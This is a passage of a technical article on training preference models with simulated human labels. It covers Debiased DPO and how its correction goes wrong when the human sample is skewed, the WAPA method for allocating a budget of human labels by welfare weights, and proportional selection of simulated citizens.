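With random flips, the correction closed 77% to 92% of the gap to training on true labels. With the small model's mistakes, it closed about 60%, although the two kinds of label disagreed at nearly the same rate (38% against 40%). The last row is closer to what a developer would face, since a real labeler's errors follow patterns.

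These tests also lack an important baseline, a policy trained only on the 20% of comparisons with true labels. By the rule from the theory section, a label with a 40% chance of being wrong carries about one twenty-fifth as much information as a true one. In every 100 comparisons, the 80 with only noisy labels would therefore carry about as much information as three true labels, compared with the 20 true labels already available. Much of the improvement may come from giving the true labels more influence, and a developer might have done nearly as well by discarding the noisy ones.

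Xia and colleagues also present a version that doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. Its guarantee is stronger in one respect, because its bound multiplies the error in the preference estimates by the error in the weights, and the product stays small if either is small. But its gains were smaller. In a summary task where the two labeling models agreed 78% of the time, the basic version raised the win rate from 77.6% to 79.0%, while training only on the better model's labels gave 84.3%.

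### A correction learned from the wrong people

The weights in Debiased DPO adjust for which responses people compared but not for who compared them. The method assumes that one set of human preferences applies to the whole dataset. If the people who supply the human labels differ from the people the simulator stands in for, the correction can make the results worse.

In the theory section's example of two equally sized groups, the simulator understates support for response 1 by six points in group A (74% instead of 80%) and overstates it by 28 points in group B (38% instead of 10%). If only members of group A answer the developer's survey, the correction adds six points to the pooled share, raising it from 56% to 62%. The true share is 45%, so the "debiased" labels are further from it than the raw ones.

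| Share of human labels from group B | Measured error | Corrected share for response 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −6 points | 62% |
| 10% | −2.6 points | 58.6% |
| 18% | about 0 | about 56% |
| 50% | +11 points | 45% |

The correction moves the labels in the wrong direction when group B makes up less than about 18% of the human sample. At about 18%, the errors in the sample cancel out, and a developer would conclude that the simulator has no bias.

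A conditioned policy doesn't avoid the problem. If it fits each group separately and all the human labels come from group A, it still learns that 38% of group B prefers response 1. It also overcorrects for group A, learning 86% instead of 80%, because the correction comes entirely from group A but only half of the simulated labels do.

Weighting by person would fix this if the sample contained some members of group B. If they supply 10% of the human labels but make up half of the population, each of their labels should get a weight of 5 and each of group A's a weight of 5/9. The measured error then becomes 11 points and the corrected share is right. The correction is noisier, though, because a few people now determine half of it. If the sample contains nobody from group B, no weights can recover the error for that group.

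### Deciding whose labels to replace

Ding and colleagues' method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), divides a fixed number of human labels among individuals according to how badly the simulator represents each one and how much the developer wants to favor particular groups.

They first need a score for how well a person's labels represent that person, which they call supervision utility. For each comparison, the simulator gives a probability p̂ that the person prefers response 1, and the person's own label Y is 1 or 0. The Brier loss is the squared difference between them. A simulator that says 0.7 has a loss of 0.09 if the person prefers response 1 and 0.49 if they prefer response 2. A comparison with a human label has no loss, so for person i with M comparisons the utility is:

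$$U_i = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j\ \text{not asked}} (\hat p_{ij}-Y_{ij})^2$$

(The definition uses the expected loss because nobody knows Y in advance.) A simulator that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 on every comparison, so it scores 75% with no human labels, which makes utilities on this scale look more impressive than they are.

The next step combines everyone's utilities into one number, the social welfare:

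$$J = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

The inequality parameter ρ determines how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone with low utility. At ρ = 1 a gain counts the same for everyone, and as ρ falls below 1, gains for badly represented people count for more. At ρ = 0, a logarithm replaces the power. The priority weight γ changes w_i so that a member of a group the developer has chosen to favor gets γ times the weight of anyone else. When ρ and γ are both 1, J is average utility. The constant ε is 0.5 in most of the experiments.

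To maximize J, a developer would have to know where the simulator is wrong before asking anyone. WAPA estimates this with other models. The simulator in the experiments was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and three much larger ones (Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) served as references. Each reads the same profile and predicts the same preference. With μ for the average of their probabilities, the estimated loss on a comparison is:

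$$s = \mu(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\mu)\,\hat p^2 = (\hat p-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu)$$

If the simulator's prediction is 0.8 and the references average 0.3, s is 0.25 + 0.21 = 0.46. The first term measures how far the simulator is from the references, and the second measures the uncertainty in the references. In an ablation, the first term alone produced nearly the same average utility as the full score.

WAPA then allocates the labels one at a time. At each step it selects the comparison that would raise estimated welfare most, updates that person's estimated utility, and repeats until the budget runs out. This provably maximizes estimated welfare, though not necessarily true welfare, whereas rules that look only one step ahead often miss the best overall solution. It works because a person's best remaining comparison never has a larger estimated gain than the previous one, and with ρ at or below 1 each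 further gain to the same person is worth no more than the last. WAPA therefore never has to accept a small gain first to reach a larger one.

### One choice between two people

Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, each have 20 comparisons, and the next human label can go to either. Ana's estimated utility is 0.75, and her most promising comparison has an estimated loss of 0.30. Ben's utility is 0.90, and his most promising comparison has an estimated loss of 0.40. Ben belongs to the priority group. Leaving out factors that are the same for both, the gain in welfare is approximately:

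$$s \times \text{priority weight} \times (U+0.5)^{\rho-1}$$

| Setting | Gain from asking Ana | Gain from asking Ben | Who gets the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, ρ = 1 | 0.300 | 0.400 | Ben |
| γ = 1, ρ = −5 | 0.079 | 0.053 | Ana |
| γ = 2, ρ = −5 | 0.079 | 0.106 | Ben |

If only the average matters, Ben gets the human label because the simulator's error on his comparison is larger. With ρ at −5, Ana gets it because her labels are worse overall. If Ben's priority is then doubled, he gets it again, and his estimated utility rises by 0.40/20, to 0.92. If his next comparison has an estimated loss of 0.28, the gain from labeling it under the last setting is 0.068, so the following label goes to Ana.

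### What a 20% budget buys

Ding and colleagues tested WAPA mainly on Roleplay, Singh and colleagues' dataset of invented people, so "asking a person" meant looking up the dataset's synthetic label. The collection of African profiles contains 77 people with 612 comparisons each, so a 20% budget allows 9,424 labels. The priority group was a random tenth of the people. The table gives utilities for this collection with γ = 2 and ρ = −5.

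| How the 20% was chosen | Average | Worst-served 10% | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels from people | 81.87% | 77.05% | 80.96% |
| At random | 85.53% | 81.81% | 84.87% |
| Where the simulator is uncertain | 86.77% | 82.09% | 87.29% |
| Where the references disagree with each other | 87.35% | 83.22% | 90.95% |
| WAPA | 90.24% | 87.11% | 94.43% |
| Best possible choice, knowing all the labels | 96.72% | 95.13% | 99.61% |

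WAPA was clearly better at finding mistakes. Based on the accuracy figures for this collection, about 45% of the simulator labels it replaced were wrong, compared with about 22% of the simulator's labels overall.

Routing by the simulator's uncertainty did little for the worst-served people, because that uncertainty wasn't a good guide to whom the simulator misjudged. In the four main collections, this rule raised the average by 1.1 to 1.2 points more than random selection did, but it raised the worst-served tenth by less than half a point more, even though Ding and colleagues had given it the same welfare weights as WAPA.

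Much of WAPA's advantage comes from the reference models' better predictions. If the developer had used the references' average predictions for every comparison and collected no human labels, average utility would have been 85.27%, and 83.33% for the worst-served tenth. For the worst-served tenth, that is better than keeping the small simulator and buying 9,424 labels at random. When the references' predictions filled in the comparisons without human labels, WAPA's lead over random selection shrank from 4.7 points to 1.6 on average, and from 5.3 to 1.0 for the worst-served tenth. The researchers kept the comparisons WAPA had chosen for the small simulator, so a new selection might have widened the lead again. A developer with access to the stronger models should probably use them as the simulator first, then decide about human labels.

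### Small differences in the trained policies

The researchers then trained policies with DPO. Each policy received a person's profile and learned from a mixture of 20% dataset labels and 80% simulated probabilities. They measured how well the policy's implied preferences predicted labels on new prompts, for people in the training data and for new people. The table shows the results on the African collection for people in the training data.

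| Training labels | Average utility | Worst-served 10% | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All simulated | 83.36% | 78.40% | 75.2% |
| 20% from the dataset, at random | 84.07% | 79.64% | 76.2% |
| 20% from the dataset, chosen by WAPA | 84.77% | 81.23% | 77.6% |
| All from the dataset | 85.01% | 81.82% | 77.8% |

Ding and colleagues report that WAPA recovered 75–86% of the average gap between the all-simulated and fully labeled policies. In this collection, WAPA recovered 1.41 points of a 1.65-point gap and random selection recovered 0.71. Using WAPA instead of random selection therefore added 0.7 points of utility, or between one and two correct predictions per hundred. Across all four collections, WAPA beat the strongest competing method by 0.30 to 0.52 points on average and by 0.70 to 1.33 points for the worst-served tenth. These differences are small but consistent,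 and they are larger for the people with the worst labels.

The recovery rate also depends heavily on the model. In the two collections where the researchers tried both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, full labels improved Llama's average by 6.1 to 6.4 points. WAPA improved it by about two points, a recovery of 28.5–33.1%. Llama gained more points from WAPA than Qwen did, but recovered a much smaller fraction of the gain from full labels.

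Changing the welfare settings made almost no difference to the policies. The researchers tried four combinations of γ and ρ in two collections, and no measure for people in the training data changed by more than 0.13 points. When they doubled the priority group's weight at ρ = 1, the group's labels improved by 9 to 10 points, but the policy served the group about 0.1 points worse. One likely reason is that a single policy learns from everyone, so one person's label also affects what it learns about similar people. The effects are also small enough to be chance, since the researchers trained each policy only once. A developer therefore can't assume that collecting more labels from a group will give that group a better policy.

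A simple refinement of the simulated labels helped the worst-served people more than any change in the welfare settings did. After WAPA had chosen its comparisons, Ding and colleagues applied a prediction-powered method to the remaining 80%. The method could smooth the simulator's predictions across people with similar profiles and also add a correction learned from the dataset labels, but its selection step picked smoothing alone in all eight tests. The Brier loss on those comparisons fell by 11–12%. The policies' average utility changed by less than 0.1 points, but the worst-served tenth gained between 0.25 and 0.58 points.

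Combining WAPA with a correction like Debiased DPO would take extra care, because the correction needs a random sample and WAPA selects comparisons on which the simulator is probably wrong. A simple correction would apply the 45% error rate on those comparisons to the rest, where the rate was about 17%.

### How far the results apply to real people

Each Roleplay profile contains details that determine the person's choices, so a large model can infer most of the labels by reading it carefully. In a check by Ding and colleagues, DeepSeek matched 79% of the labels. The people with low utility in this dataset are mostly those whose profiles a small model misreads. Real people also have preferences that their profiles don't mention, and no reference model can infer those by reading more carefully.

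The researchers tested label selection on real data, though they didn't train policies on it. They used OpinionQA answers from 3,130 Americans to 30 survey questions each. With 20% of the answers chosen by WAPA, average utility was between 57.4% and 59.5% in the four regions, compared with 53.6–55.4% for random selection. But the questions had three to five options, and giving every option the same probability scores between 60% and 67% on this measure without any human answers. That would have beaten every mixture of real answers and the small simulator's predictions, because the simulator was so confident in its wrong answers. WAPA still found errors faster than random selection, but the simulated answers weren't worth keeping in that form.

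They also had 13 people rank free responses from four policies for 96 combinations of profile and prompt. The raters gave WAPA's policy an average rank of 2.30, where 1 is best, compared with 2.31 for the fully labeled policy, 2.65 for the uncertainty-based one and 2.75 for the random one. The fully labeled policy came first most often, in 38% of cases, compared with 27% for WAPA's. The raters were judging on behalf of invented people, and on the 20 cases with more than one rater, two raters ordered a pair of responses the same way 48% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Language models didn't provide a useful check, as DeepSeek ranked the random policy first on the same cases.

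A test with real people would be harder to organize than these experiments suggest. A router can send a comparison to any competent rater, but questions about Ana's preferences have to go to Ana. At γ = 2 and ρ = 1, more than a third of the budget went to the priority group. In the African collection, seven people would each have to answer roughly 450 comparisons. People who are hard to simulate may also be hard to recruit, or unwilling to answer that many.

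### When the reference models make the same mistake

WAPA can find an error only if the reference models don't share it. Suppose the simulator and the references all give response 1 a probability of 0.8, but the person would choose response 2 nine times in ten. The estimated loss is 0.16, but the true expected loss is 0.58. If this happened on all the person's comparisons, WAPA would estimate their utility at 0.84 when it was 0.42. A negative ρ would then make the person worse off, because it moves labels away from people who seem well represented.

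Shared errors are likely, since Zerhoudi found that different models make many of the same mistakes on survey questions. Ding and colleagues show that WAPA doesn't depend on any one reference model. With a single reference model, it still beat the other selection rules on all three measures in every main collection. This eases concern about a fault in one model but is weak evidence about a fault common to all of them, which would be hard to detect in a dataset whose labels come from GPT-4o.

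A developer could guard against this by reserving part of the budget for comparisons chosen at random. If a tenth of the 9,424 labels were random, each of the 77 people would answer about 12. At an error rate of 25%, 12 labels give a standard error of about 12 percentage points, which is too large to judge the simulator's accuracy for one person. For a group of eight people, the standard error falls to about four points, small enough to notice if the simulator is much worse for them than the references suggest. The developer could also use these labels to compute a correction.

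### Who sets the priorities

Maximizing the average is a choice about whom to serve. Ding and colleagues prove that it can leave a group far below an acceptable standard even when the budget is enough to bring every group up to standard. They also prove that, when the groups don't overlap, some set of weights always produces an allocation that meets all the standards the budget can meet. The proof doesn't establish who should set the standards. In their example, the developer of a tutoring assistant gives more weight to students who prefer guiding questions to short answers. A student who wants short answers may disagree with that choice.

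Prioritizing a named group can conflict with prioritizing whoever is worst served. In one test, the researchers gave priority to the tenth of people with the lowest estimated utility at the start. Raising γ to 2 and lowering ρ to −5 improved that group's labels by 3.3 to 3.8 points, but lowered the utility of the final bottom tenth by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Some of the original group had moved out of the bottom tenth, and others had taken their place. If ρ is low enough and a single allocation is best for the person with the lowest utility, WAPA's objective leads to that allocation whatever the priority weights.

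Even choosing the constant ε involves a value judgment. In the African collection, raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the priority group's utility from 93.8% to 95.0% and lowered that of the worst-served tenth from 87.3% to 87.0%. A developer who publishes γ and ρ but not ε has therefore not fully disclosed the priorities.

### Choosing whom to simulate

A similar question arises in simulation-augmented generation, a proposal in which a model consults simulated people while it answers a question. If asked whether a country should have compulsory military service, the model would simulate some of the country's citizens and combine their views into one answer. Simulating everyone would be too slow. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) work out how to select a few citizens so that groups are represented in proportion to their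 size.

Suppose there are 300 simulated people and the model can consult ten. A group of 60 with similar views makes up a fifth of the total, so at least two of the ten places should go to views close to its own. The method gives each simulated person one unit of money and sets the price of a place at 30 units. It then gradually relaxes how close a view must be for someone to support it. Whenever a view's supporters can jointly afford a place, they buy it and their money is gone, so a large group can't take every place. The simulated people can be a random sample of the population, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the population's size. For eight billion people, ten places and an allowance of four percentage points in group size, the formula gives about 9,000 simulated people.

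In tests on political questions and personal advice, the method met its standard of proportionality more often than random selection or standard clustering did. Kraiczy and colleagues measured this against the views of the simulated people, not those of the real people they represent. Their guarantee for real people weakens as the largest gap between a simulated response and the person's actual preference grows. A group that the simulator misjudges would still get its two places, but they would reflect views the group doesn't hold.
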